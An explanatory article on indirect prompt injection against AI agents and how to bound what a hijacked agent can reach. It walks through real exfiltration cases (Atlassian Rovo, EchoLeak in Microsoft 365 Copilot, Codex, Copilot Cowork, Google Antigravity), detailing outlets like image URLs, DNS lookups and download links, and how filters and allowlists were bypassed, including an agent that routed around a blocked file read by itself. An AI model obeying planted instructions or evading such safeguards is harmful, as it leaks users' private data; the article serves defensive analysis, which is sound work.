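# Data reachability and indirect prompt injection: how data an AI agent can read becomes data an attacker can steal

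## What does an AI agent read, and how can text it reads give it orders?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, calling tools and reading what they return. People use agents to sort email, search company documents, write software and browse the web. These tasks involve reading text from strangers, such as web pages, incoming messages and comments in shared files. An attacker can put instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. How much an attacker can steal this way depends on the agent's data reachability, meaning which data it can get at, either directly or through a series of steps. For example, a hijacked assistant with access to a company's whole file store can leak far more than one with access to a single calendar.

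### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text. An ordinary program around it does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request with other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to run a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

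The context is all the text the model is given at one time, joined from every source into one sequence. Models process this text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. In Codex, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a paragraph that came in with the third tool call is still there at the fortieth. It also stays when the user sends a new message, because Codex resends the earlier conversation. Codex replaces the context with a shorter version only when the context grows too long.

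A tool is any function the model can ask the program to run. Codex has one for running commands on the user's computer and another for searching the web, and users can add more through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside programs to offer tools to an agent. Codex restricts which files and network connections its own command tool can use, but as Bolin notes, those restrictions do not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and that many of those tools give access to private data and many bring in text from outsiders.

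Connectors are tools that link an agent to a user's accounts for mail, files, calendars and customer records. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists organisations with assistants connected in this way among those at risk from prompt injection. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the program loads into the context of later ones.

Suppose an office worker asks her assistant to summarise the morning's mail. By the time the model writes the summary, its context might hold the following:

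1. system instructions from the company that built the assistant;
2. descriptions of the tools it can call;
3. notes from memory about her job and preferences;
4. her request;
5. the full text of the morning's messages, as the mail connector returned them.

Anyone who knows her address can write part of that mail text.

### One sequence, with labels

Developers label the parts of a prompt by role. In the system Bolin describes, the roles in the initial prompt are, from highest to lowest priority, system, developer, user and assistant. Agents also have a role for tool output. Its label is supposed to mean that the model should use the content but never obey it, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and nothing outside the model enforces them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack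 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such labels as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In this attack, someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form, the website pastes it into its own command, and the database runs the result. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database can never run the text. This works because SQL's grammar lets a parser tell a command from a value. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

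Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned against relying on the analogy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that the analogy leads engineers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and at that level there is no distinction between data and instructions for a fix to enforce. He prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program with more privileges than they have into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so he recommends limiting the damage they can do.

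### Indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that a prompt injection attacker need not take part in the conversation, whereas early discussions had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone plants instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve later. An agent that reads the data may follow those instructions. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats the line as an order rather than as part of the document it should be assessing.

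Any place where an attacker can write and the agent reads is an injection point. Greshake and colleagues listed web pages that attackers push up the search rankings, emails, code in public repositories, images, and text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. In one of their tests, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser acted on web page text that was invisible to human readers. A short planted instruction could also make the model fetch a longer one. An attack could outlast the conversation if the model copied the planted text into memory and read it again in a later session.

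They described exfiltration, the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it, as one possible outcome. In their example, an assistant can read mail, look up personal data and send messages, and a single incoming email could make it use all of those abilities for the email's sender. Such a theft requires the attacker's text, private data the agent can reach, and a way to send that data out.

Attackers have become subtler since then. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. In one example, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, an email looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring. Among ordinary action items, it said that the reader's assistant had full authority to extract an employee's name and address and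 submit them to a "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases finds little in such a message, because real colleagues write similar emails.

### Why models still follow planted instructions

Ye and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from those activations. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the label's effect. They then relabelled the user's messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. If labels determined how the models represented text, the probe should have classified these messages as "tool". In four open models, it instead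 gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent and "tool" no more than 20 percent. These models represented text that sounded like a user much as they represented text from a user.

The probe's scores also tracked the agent's behaviour. The team hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had been asked to summarise, and varied only the words around the command, using 212 different framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2 percent of the time where the probe gave the command its lowest "user" scores and 70 percent of the time where it gave the highest. Because the command stayed the same, the attacker's request itself is unlikely to explain the difference. The probed models were mid-sized, though, and the largest commercial models may represent roles more distinctly.

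There is also a theoretical argument that no amount of training can make the separation perfect. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source. If both origins are equally likely, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

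$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. It is 1 when the two never overlap and 0 when they are identical. With a TV of 0.98 the observer still errs 1 percent of the time, and an attacker is free to search for wordings that fall in that 1 percent.

Trusted and untrusted text are certain to overlap in how the model represents them at its input, because the word "should" becomes the same list of numbers in a system instruction and in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that there is also overlap deeper in the network, where surrounding text has altered the numbers. From this they argue that no defence working solely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that rewording untrusted text will never change a decision such as whether to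 call a tool. Their result does not establish how often attacks succeed. It also does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, block untrusted text entirely from the parts of the model that make decisions, or hand the decision on tool calls to a separate program.

Defences inside the model can still help a lot. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds small learned gates to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The gates let each part of the mechanism reduce the weight of untrusted text, for instance to a tenth of normal. Shilov, Yang and colleagues then attacked the open model GPT-OSS-20B with a second model they had trained to write injections. The strongest attacker succeeded 97 percent of the time against the plain model and 10 percent against the gated one. The benchmark's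 stock attacks had never succeeded against either model, so a test with fixed attack texts would have rated the undefended model as safe. The gates never close completely, so some untrusted text still gets through and the limit from the theorem still holds.

The newest commercial models resist most attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the model withstood 99.79 percent of indirect injection attempts in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A harder test used 1,810 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had picked from its public red-teaming contests. In that test, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent, down from 27.0 percent. The second figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve, because sending 15 emails takes little more effort than sending one.

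### Search by similarity

Most organisations have far more text than a context window can hold, so an agent has to search for what it needs. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a document store and putting the best matches into the model's context before it answers. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the standard pipeline:

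1. The system cuts each document into passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The system saves the vectors in a vector store, a database that finds the passages closest in meaning to a query.
4. When a question comes in, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the store returns the closest few passages.
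5. The system adds those passages to the context, and the model writes its answer.

Ordinary file systems control access with an access-control list, which is stored with a document or table and records who may read or change it. The file server checks the list whenever someone opens the file. Similarity search doesn't check permissions unless someone builds in a check.

A small example shows the consequence. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but here three will do, standing roughly for how much a text concerns pay, engineers and scheduling. A contractor asks the company assistant, "What do senior engineers earn here?", and the question becomes the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The store holds three passages:

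| Passage | Who may open the file | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file: names and pay of senior engineers | Human resources only | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Staff handbook: managers review pay every April | All staff and contractors | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Lab guide: engineers book the test lab a week ahead | All staff and contractors | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

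The score is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. All the vectors here have length 1, so we can calculate it by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. For the salary file, that gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. If the store returns the top two passages, the contractor's assistant gets the salary file and the handbook.

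The head of human resources would get the same two passages for the same question, because the calculation uses only the vectors of the question and the passage, not the column showing who may open each file. A system can check permissions in a separate step if it kept them when it built the index. Otherwise, the index can hold restricted files that anyone's question may retrieve.

An agent's model often writes the search query itself, based on whatever is in its context. If an email from outside the company leads the agent to look up what senior engineers earn, the query gets the same vector as the contractor's question, and the salary file again ranks first, with a score of 0.96.

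## How does data an agent can read end up with an attacker?

A salary file in an agent's context is still inside the company. To steal it, an attacker needs the agent, or the program that displays its answers, to do something the attacker can observe. A 2026 attack on Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, shows the full process. Rovo works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, where teams track tasks as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents.

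### The theft from Rovo

The attack comes from PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, which the AI security firm published on 5 August 2026. The demonstration went as follows:

1. A user who wanted help with their Jira tickets uploaded a document called "Backlog Guide". It contained hidden instructions from an attacker.
2. The user asked Rovo to organise the tickets, and Rovo searched Jira and Confluence.
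3. The search results entered the context, which already held the attacker's instructions. Following those instructions, Rovo composed a web address that began with the attacker's site and ended with text from the tickets and documents.
4. Rovo opened that address with its URL retrieval tool, which exists to read web pages.
5. The attacker's web server logged the request, and the attacker read the stolen text in the log.

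Opening a web page sends its address to a server, and servers usually log the addresses they receive. Any data in the address reaches the server, even if the server replies with an empty page. A tool that only reads web pages can therefore also send data out.

Rovo did not ask the user to approve the request. When the user reopened the chat, it showed the suggested ticket updates but no sign of the attack.

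PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click". The security news site The Hacker News (2026) considers the term inexact, because the victim has to give Rovo the poisoned file and then ask it for something. PromptArmor also names support tickets and data from connected apps as injection points. These would require less from the victim, because they can reach Rovo without an upload.

Rovo follows the permissions of the person using it, so the attack reached only data that the user could already open. The attack let that data leave by a route the user had not chosen.

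### Why turning off web search did not help

Administrators can turn off Rovo's web search for a whole organisation. PromptArmor did so, and the attack still worked, because the setting stopped Rovo from searching but left it the tool for opening pages. The attacker did not need a search engine, since the hidden instructions already included the address of the attacker's site.

The URL tool also opened addresses without checking where they came from. An address that existed before Rovo searched Jira cannot contain the text of the user's tickets, but Rovo can put that text into an address it composes after the search.

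PromptArmor is the only source for the finding about the web search setting, but a second firm, Varonis Threat Labs, independently found that an attacker could make Rovo send internal data to an outside server. The attack, which Varonis called RovoBlast, only required a signed-in user to click a link that filled Rovo's chat box with the attacker's instructions. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, the data left through ResearchAgent, a built-in Rovo tool that browses websites on its own. The attacker did not need to know where the victim worked, because if the link left the organisation blank, Atlassian sent it to the victim's default one.

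### Has Atlassian fixed it?

Atlassian has fixed RovoBlast, but it is unclear whether it has fixed the attack through uploaded files. PromptArmor reported that attack to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August with a warning that Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News found no update to the report as of 8 August.

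The RovoBlast fix came on 8 July, and the person who reported the flaw confirmed that the fix worked. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks later, so there is little reason to assume the July fix also dealt with hidden instructions in files. Neither firm reported that anyone had used its attack against a real organisation.

In a statement to SecurityWeek about RovoBlast, an Atlassian spokesperson said the company was helping customers set up protective controls and investing in "additional solutions". The spokesperson described this as a class of attack that affects AI systems across the industry and advised customers to verify that content comes from a trusted source. That advice is hard to follow for a support queue because its purpose is to receive text from strangers.

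Administrators may now have a workaround, since turning off Rovo's web access might disable the tool that PromptArmor exploited. Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo*, an undated help page for administrators, describes two switches that are both on by default. "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public web pages, and "Web search" controls whether it can search for them. The page does not mention the attack. It also warns that a connected tool may keep working when web access is off, and such a tool could give an attacker another way to get data out.

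### The three conditions

The Rovo attack fits a pattern that Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If Willison is right, removing any one of them should have stopped the theft from Rovo.

If Rovo had no access to Jira, Confluence or any connected app, the hidden instructions would still reach the model and Rovo might still open the attacker's address, but it would have much less data to include in it. It could still leak anything private that the user had typed into the conversation. A Google DeepMind team built a test around this risk (described in Willison, 2025). In the test, a user mentions something like a passport number and then asks the agent to summarise the latest email, which contains instructions to send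 the number to an attacker. The agent does not need to look up the number because it is already in its context.

Disconnecting an app can also restrict an agent less than an administrator expects. According to The Hacker News, blocking Rovo for one Jira app on a site with several leaves Rovo's search and chat available as long as another still has Rovo enabled.

Now suppose Rovo keeps its access but the user never uploads the poisoned file. Rovo organises the tickets and sends nothing to the attacker. But banning uploads would not remove all untrusted content, because outsiders can still write support tickets. It also would not have stopped RovoBlast, whose instructions arrived through a link and appeared in the user's own chat box. An administrator would have to close every injection point to remove Rovo's exposure to untrusted content.

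Finally, if Rovo could not open web addresses, it might still obey the file and collect the tickets, but they would not reach the attacker's log unless Rovo had another way to send data out. It may well have had one, because it also displays images from addresses that the model writes. PromptArmor identifies this as a second way for data to leave, although it did not demonstrate a full attack on Rovo that way.

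Willison observes that software companies have usually responded to these attacks by blocking the route by which data leaves. This prevents the theft, but injected instructions can still make the agent do harm that doesn't require sending data out, such as altering or deleting records.

An agent that meets all three conditions can leak data to an attacker, but it may not, because the model may ignore the injection. The chance of a leak depends on the model and the attack.

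### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, met all three conditions in early 2025. Microsoft had added safeguards, but in January researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a way past them and named the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked, which only required the attacker to send an employee one email.

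Microsoft used a classifier to catch prompt injections in incoming content. The email got past the classifier because it read like an ordinary business request to a human recipient. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in any answer, so that the employee would not learn where the instructions came from. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved it along with internal material.

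Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attacker used its answer to get data out. The instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive details from its context into a web address and link to that address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter that removed external links from answers. It recognised the usual form of link in Markdown, the notation that chat programs convert into formatted text, but missed links that put a label in the sentence and the address further down.

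A link leaks data only when someone clicks it, so the attacker had Copilot present the address as an image, which the chat window requests as soon as it displays the answer. Another safeguard limited the chat window to loading images from approved domains. One of these domains belonged to Microsoft Teams and offered a service that fetches previews of other web pages. The attacker had Copilot route the image request through that service, which contacted the attacker's server and passed on the stolen data.

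The list of approved domains failed because it restricted only the address that the chat window itself contacted. The chat window contacted an approved Microsoft address, and a Microsoft server then contacted the attacker's address. The Rovo attack needed no intermediate server because Rovo's tool opened the attacker's address directly.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

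Willison lists demonstrations of data theft from commercial AI products going back to ChatGPT in April 2023, with Google Bard, Amazon Q and Slack among the later ones. This makes it doubtful that EchoLeak was, as Reddy and Gujral write, the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production. EchoLeak stands out because it got past many safeguards and the victim only had to receive an email and use the assistant normally.

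### The main kinds of outlet

An outlet is any action of the agent or its interface whose effect an attacker can observe, and which can therefore carry data out. Willison considers the ways a tool could do this "almost limitless". Most of them belong to one of these kinds:

| Outlet | How the data travels | Where the attacker reads it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address the agent composes | A tool opens a web address that contains the data | Web server log | PromptArmor's attack on Rovo |
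| Image that loads automatically | The chat window requests an image whose address contains the data | Web server log | EchoLeak |
| Message | The agent sends an email or chat message | Inbox | Google DeepMind's test scenario |
| Shared file or record | The agent writes the data somewhere the attacker can look | The file or record itself | GitHub's MCP server |
| Name lookup | A computer looks up a site name that contains the data | Name server log | An agent that can run network commands |

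A company that reviews every tool call could still miss data theft through images, because the agent does not call a tool to load them. It only writes text, and the user's chat window requests the images. An ordinary link works similarly, except that the user has to click it.

The GitHub case shows how data can leak through a shared record. GitHub hosts public and private software projects, and its official MCP server lets agents work with them. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project. An agent that read a malicious issue could copy information from the owner's private projects into a pull request, a proposed code change that other people can inspect. Willison points out that this MCP server supplied all three conditions by itself.

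Name lookups can leak data even when a firewall blocks the attacker's website. Before a computer contacts a site, it asks the domain name system (DNS) to translate the site's name into a numeric address. The owner of a domain can run the server that answers lookups for names within it. If an agent looks up a name that starts with a password and ends with the attacker's domain, the lookup can deliver the password to the attacker's server before there is a connection for the firewall to block. A name can have at most 253 characters, so stealing documents this way is slow, but that is enough for a password or an access key.

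### What the user asked for and what the attacker asked for

Stolen data can enter the agent's context because the user's task requires it, or only because an injection made the agent fetch it. The Jira tickets in PromptArmor's demonstration were in the context because the user wanted them organised. PromptArmor does not make clear whether Rovo needed the Confluence documents for the same task, but it warns that an attacker can use an injection to steal anything Rovo can access, including data from connected apps.

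In RovoBlast, the user had asked for nothing, so the attacker's instructions determined what Rovo looked for. In tests, the Varonis researchers extracted data including a private access key from Confluence. To find out what such an attack could reach, they asked Rovo what data it could see. According to SecurityWeek, its answer included Jira, Confluence, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, relational databases and archived content. A model can be wrong about its own access, but the researchers did take data from Jira, Confluence and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files.

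Data the agent needs for its task and data it can merely reach call for different defences. Suppose a user whose account can open 20,000 Confluence pages asks an agent to organise 30 tickets. If the agent can read only the tickets, an injection cannot make it fetch the pages. But the agent has to read the tickets to do its job, so an injection could still make it send their contents to the attacker. Protecting the tickets depends on keeping the attacker's text away from the model, having the model ignore that text, or blocking the ways the agent could send data out.

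A search for data that only the attacker wants is also easier to notice in a log. For example, a search for access keys looks odd during a job organising tickets. If the attacker takes only the tickets, every search looks normal, and the only suspicious entry is the request that sends them to the attacker.

EchoLeak depended partly on what the user asked. In the attack that Reddy and Gujral describe, the user asks Copilot for sensitive information, and the email's instructions make Copilot copy it into the image address. The attacker did not have to know in advance which file was valuable, because the user's question helped bring the sensitive information into Copilot's context.

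### Are the three conditions too coarse?

An attacker can sometimes collect stolen data without any message leaving the company's network. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks demonstrated this against Atlassian's MCP server. As Willison recounts, an outsider submits a support ticket containing an injection. An employee then uses an AI tool connected to the server to deal with the ticket, and the injection runs with the employee's permissions. The stolen data goes into the same ticket, where the outsider can read it. A firewall that blocks connections to unfamiliar websites would not stop this attack.

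Willison still counts this as the lethal trifecta, which makes sense if communicating outwards means reaching the attacker by any path. On this reading, whether an action is an outlet depends on who the attacker is. If an agent copies salaries to a Confluence page that all staff can open, a dishonest employee can read them but an outsider can't.

If a second agent reads staff pages and can also browse the web, a new injection could later make it send the salaries to the outsider. A security review might have approved both agents, the first because it had no contact with the outside world and the second because the staff pages contained nothing secret at the time. Checking the conditions for each agent separately can therefore miss a theft that takes two agents.

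Under the broader reading, almost any agent that can write a file or post a comment also meets the third condition, because somebody else can read what it writes. Most useful agents read both private data and text from strangers. Atlassian enables Rovo by default on its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, with web access on. Willison advises people who combine their own tools to avoid meeting all three conditions at once, but doing so would make these assistants much less useful.

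Every attack described here needed all three conditions, so they are a good test of whether theft is possible, but they do not measure how much an attacker could take. An assistant that reads one support queue and an assistant connected to every system on Rovo's list can both meet the conditions, though a theft from the second could be far larger. Comparing the potential losses requires working out what each assistant can reach.

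## How do you work out everything an agent can reach?

An agent's reachable set is everything it could read by any chain of tool calls without fresh approval from a person, including what the links and credentials it finds would open. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password or an access key. You can work out the set in rounds:

1. List everything in the agent's context, including its memory notes and anything the user may type.
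2. Add everything the agent's tools could return, whatever the model might ask them for.
3. Look through the additions for links, credentials and identifiers such as document numbers, and add everything they open.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

In symbols, let $C$ be the items in the context. For any set of items $X$, let $\mathrm{Open}(X)$ be everything that someone could get with the agent's tools and the links, identifiers and credentials in $X$. Then

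$$R_0 = C, \qquad R_{n+1} = R_n \cup \mathrm{Open}(R_n),$$

and the process stops when $R_{n+1} = R_n$. That final set is the reachable set, $R$. Mathematicians call it a fixed point, because another round leaves it unchanged. If the number of items is finite, the process has to stop, since every round but the last adds at least one. The public web has no practical limit, so it makes sense to count only private items.

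$\mathrm{Open}$ applies to the whole set because some items are useful only together. For example, a database may need an address from one document and a password from another, and an agent that can read both can connect. A credential also counts if the agent has no tool for using it, because an attacker who receives the password can connect directly if the database accepts outside connections.

If an attacker has both an injection point and an outlet, they can steal at most the reachable set and whatever they can infer from it. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that the damage cannot exceed what the program running the agent can access. That limit is slightly too low, because in their own example the attacker steals a file of API keys, which are passwords for programs, and a key may permit more than the agent's tool used it for.

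Inference matters because facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this "aggregation exfiltration". Suppose an agent can read a team's monthly pay totals but no individual salaries. If the total falls from £25,000 to £19,500 when Ana leaves and nothing else has changed, Ana earned £5,500 a month.

### An invented company

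In this invented example, Maya asks her assistant for help with a project that has 200 files, and she expects it to read only those. But the assistant works with her account's permissions, so it can open 5,000 files, including those 200, and 20,000 messages. One of the 5,000 files is an old setup guide that contains the password to a database of 50,000 customer records. The assistant can also run commands, so it can use the password to connect to the database without asking her.

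| Stage | What it adds | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| What Maya has in mind | 200 project files | 200 |
| Everything her account can open | 4,800 other files and 20,000 messages | 25,000 |
| Everything the password opens | 50,000 customer records | 75,000 |
| One more round | Nothing | 75,000 |

The set is 375 times as large as Maya thinks. A review of her permissions would have found only 25,000, because she has no database account of her own and may never have opened the setup guide.

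An administrator could limit the assistant to the project folder. That would cut the set of reachable items to 200 if the guide is stored elsewhere, but only to 50,200 if the guide is in the folder. Deleting the guide would put the customer records out of the assistant's reach only if no message repeats the password. Changing the database password would make every old copy useless, but the assistant could reach the records again if somebody wrote the new password where it can read it.

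The number of items is only a rough measure of harm. One customer's medical history may matter more than 10,000 lunch invitations, so a useful inventory also records what kind of data each part of the set contains.

### Why the set is a ceiling

An attacker would probably get far fewer than 75,000 items from Maya's company. The model might not follow the injected instructions, or might follow them without ever reading the setup guide. The outlet might also carry data slowly, as a name lookup does.

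An attacker may also control only part of what the agent can do. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack that Manifold Security found on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The forged click can start only one of nine built-in tasks, so the attacker has less freedom than one who can inject any instruction.

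To forecast losses, you would need the chance of each of these things, which depends on the model, the attacker and the number of attempts. If each email has a 1 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. The ceiling on losses doesn't depend on how many emails the attacker sends.

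The calculated set is an upper limit on what the agent can reach only if the facts behind it are correct. If a reviewer leaves out a tool, or counts on an approval step that the product skips, the agent may be able to reach more than the set includes.

### The same question in operating systems

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a similar question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They modelled permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and rights such as "read" in the cells. Commands from a fixed list can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, rows or columns. For example, one command lets a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it.

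Harrison and colleagues' safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not have it before. The answer is trivially yes if the owner takes part, because owners can always hand out access. They therefore suggest deleting the owner, and anyone the owner trusts not to pass the right on, from the table before running the test. A similar test for an agent leaves out steps that need a person's approval, on the assumption that the person would refuse.

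They proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof builds a permission table that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. Each row represents one cell of the machine's memory, and the rights in it record the symbol stored there. The commands copy the machine's moves and create a new row whenever the machine needs more memory. A particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

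If no command can create new rows or columns, an algorithm can always find the answer, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input, and nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither in the undecidability proof. Harrison and colleagues stressed that the undecidability result does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe.

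Other researchers developed the take-grant model in response. It fixes the commands in advance, and Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out four:

- Take: if X has the "take" right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y holds.
- Grant: if X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right that X holds.
- Create: X can create something new and hold any rights over it.
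- Remove: X can give up rights that it holds.

The model represents a system as a graph, with an arrow from X to Y for the rights that X holds over Y. An algorithm can then decide whether somebody could ever acquire a given right. It runs in time proportional to the size of the graph, so it is practical even with millions of arrows. Snyder also defines theft, in which somebody acquires a right although none of its original owners grants it to anyone. An owner may still help in other ways, because someone could trick them into it.

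Both take and grant have counterparts in attacks on agents. Maya's assistant takes access to the customer database from the setup guide. An agent that sends an attacker a working download link grants them access to the file.

The reachable set is easy to calculate for an agent that only reads, if its tools and permissions are fixed and a reviewer can look up what each item opens. The calculation takes at most one more round than there are items. An agent with a terminal, which runs typed commands, can write and run any program, so no general method can work out the exact set for every such agent. A reviewer can still get an upper bound by assuming that the terminal returns everything its account could open. This may overstate what the agent can reach, but that is safer than understating it.

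### From one email to everything in the session

An injection that arrives through one connected app can steal data from all the others. In April 2026, PromptArmor reported a flaw of this kind in Codex for Everything, an update that extended OpenAI's coding agent to everyday tasks and added more than 90 plugins and features. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a user who asks Codex to review their email, which includes an outsider's message containing an injection. Codex follows the injection and writes an image address that submits a Google Form pre-filled with the text of the user's other emails, including legal correspondence and financial planning. The app submits the form when it loads the image, and the attacker reads the emails in the form's responses.

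In PromptArmor's attack, a single email let the attacker read several, all of which Codex was already reviewing. A similar flaw in the Codex desktop app for macOS exposed more. MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists API keys, source code and data from connected tools among the things an attacker could steal. Someone who could write only to a user's inbox might therefore steal source code, if the inbox and the code were both available in the same session.

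OpenAI has fixed both. In the macOS app, version 26.527.31326 stops remote images in the model's answers from loading. This removes one way to send data out but doesn't change what data the agent can reach. MITRE's entry lists no known use of the flaw by real attackers. It credits two other people with reporting the flaw and does not mention PromptArmor, which had published its findings on 21 May, so several people seem to have found this kind of flaw separately.

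### A link that opens a file to anyone

Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that can read almost anything its user can. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could get whole files out of it through image addresses. The agent can create pre-authenticated download links, which let anyone who has the link download the file without signing in.

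In the demonstration, the user uploads a skill they found online. A skill is a file of instructions for a kind of task, and five of this one's 81 lines are an injection. When the user asks for a review of their week, Cowork loads the skill, creates download links for recent files, puts the links into image addresses on the attacker's site, and sends the images to the user in a Teams message. When the user opens the message, Teams requests the images, which sends the links to the attacker, who downloads the files.

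Because of the links, the size of the outlet barely limits how much data an attacker can steal. An image address is too short to hold a large spreadsheet, but it can hold a link to one. An administrator who estimated the possible loss from the length of the addresses would greatly underestimate it.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor found that Cowork does not ask when the recipient is the user, and users cannot change this. A reviewer who relied on the documentation would have missed this way for data to leave.

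The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor first ran it in a mode that switches automatically between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then with Opus 4.7 alone. With Opus alone, the same injection took more files, including every document the user had worked on in earlier Cowork sessions that week. PromptArmor does not mention any change in the user's permissions between the runs, so the agent could apparently reach the same files both times, and the more capable model took more of them. PromptArmor gives no file counts, so the size of the difference is unclear.

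### A file barred to one tool and open to another

Google's coding agent Antigravity let users protect secret files, but only from one of its tools. Programmers often keep passwords and keys in a file called .env and list it in .gitignore, which names the files to leave out when sharing a project. By default, Antigravity's file-reading tool refuses to open files on that list. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how an attacker got around this restriction in 2025.

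The user asked the agent to follow an online guide to connecting a payment system. The page contained an injected request, in one-point type, for code and credentials. The agent tried to open .env but was blocked. It worked out a way around the block by itself, printing the file's contents with an ordinary terminal command.

The agent put the stolen data in a web address and had a second agent open that address in a browser. Antigravity's browser could open only approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anybody can create an address and see the requests sent to it. The recommended settings let the model decide when to ask for approval. An injection can influence the model's decision, so a reviewer can't count that decision as human approval.

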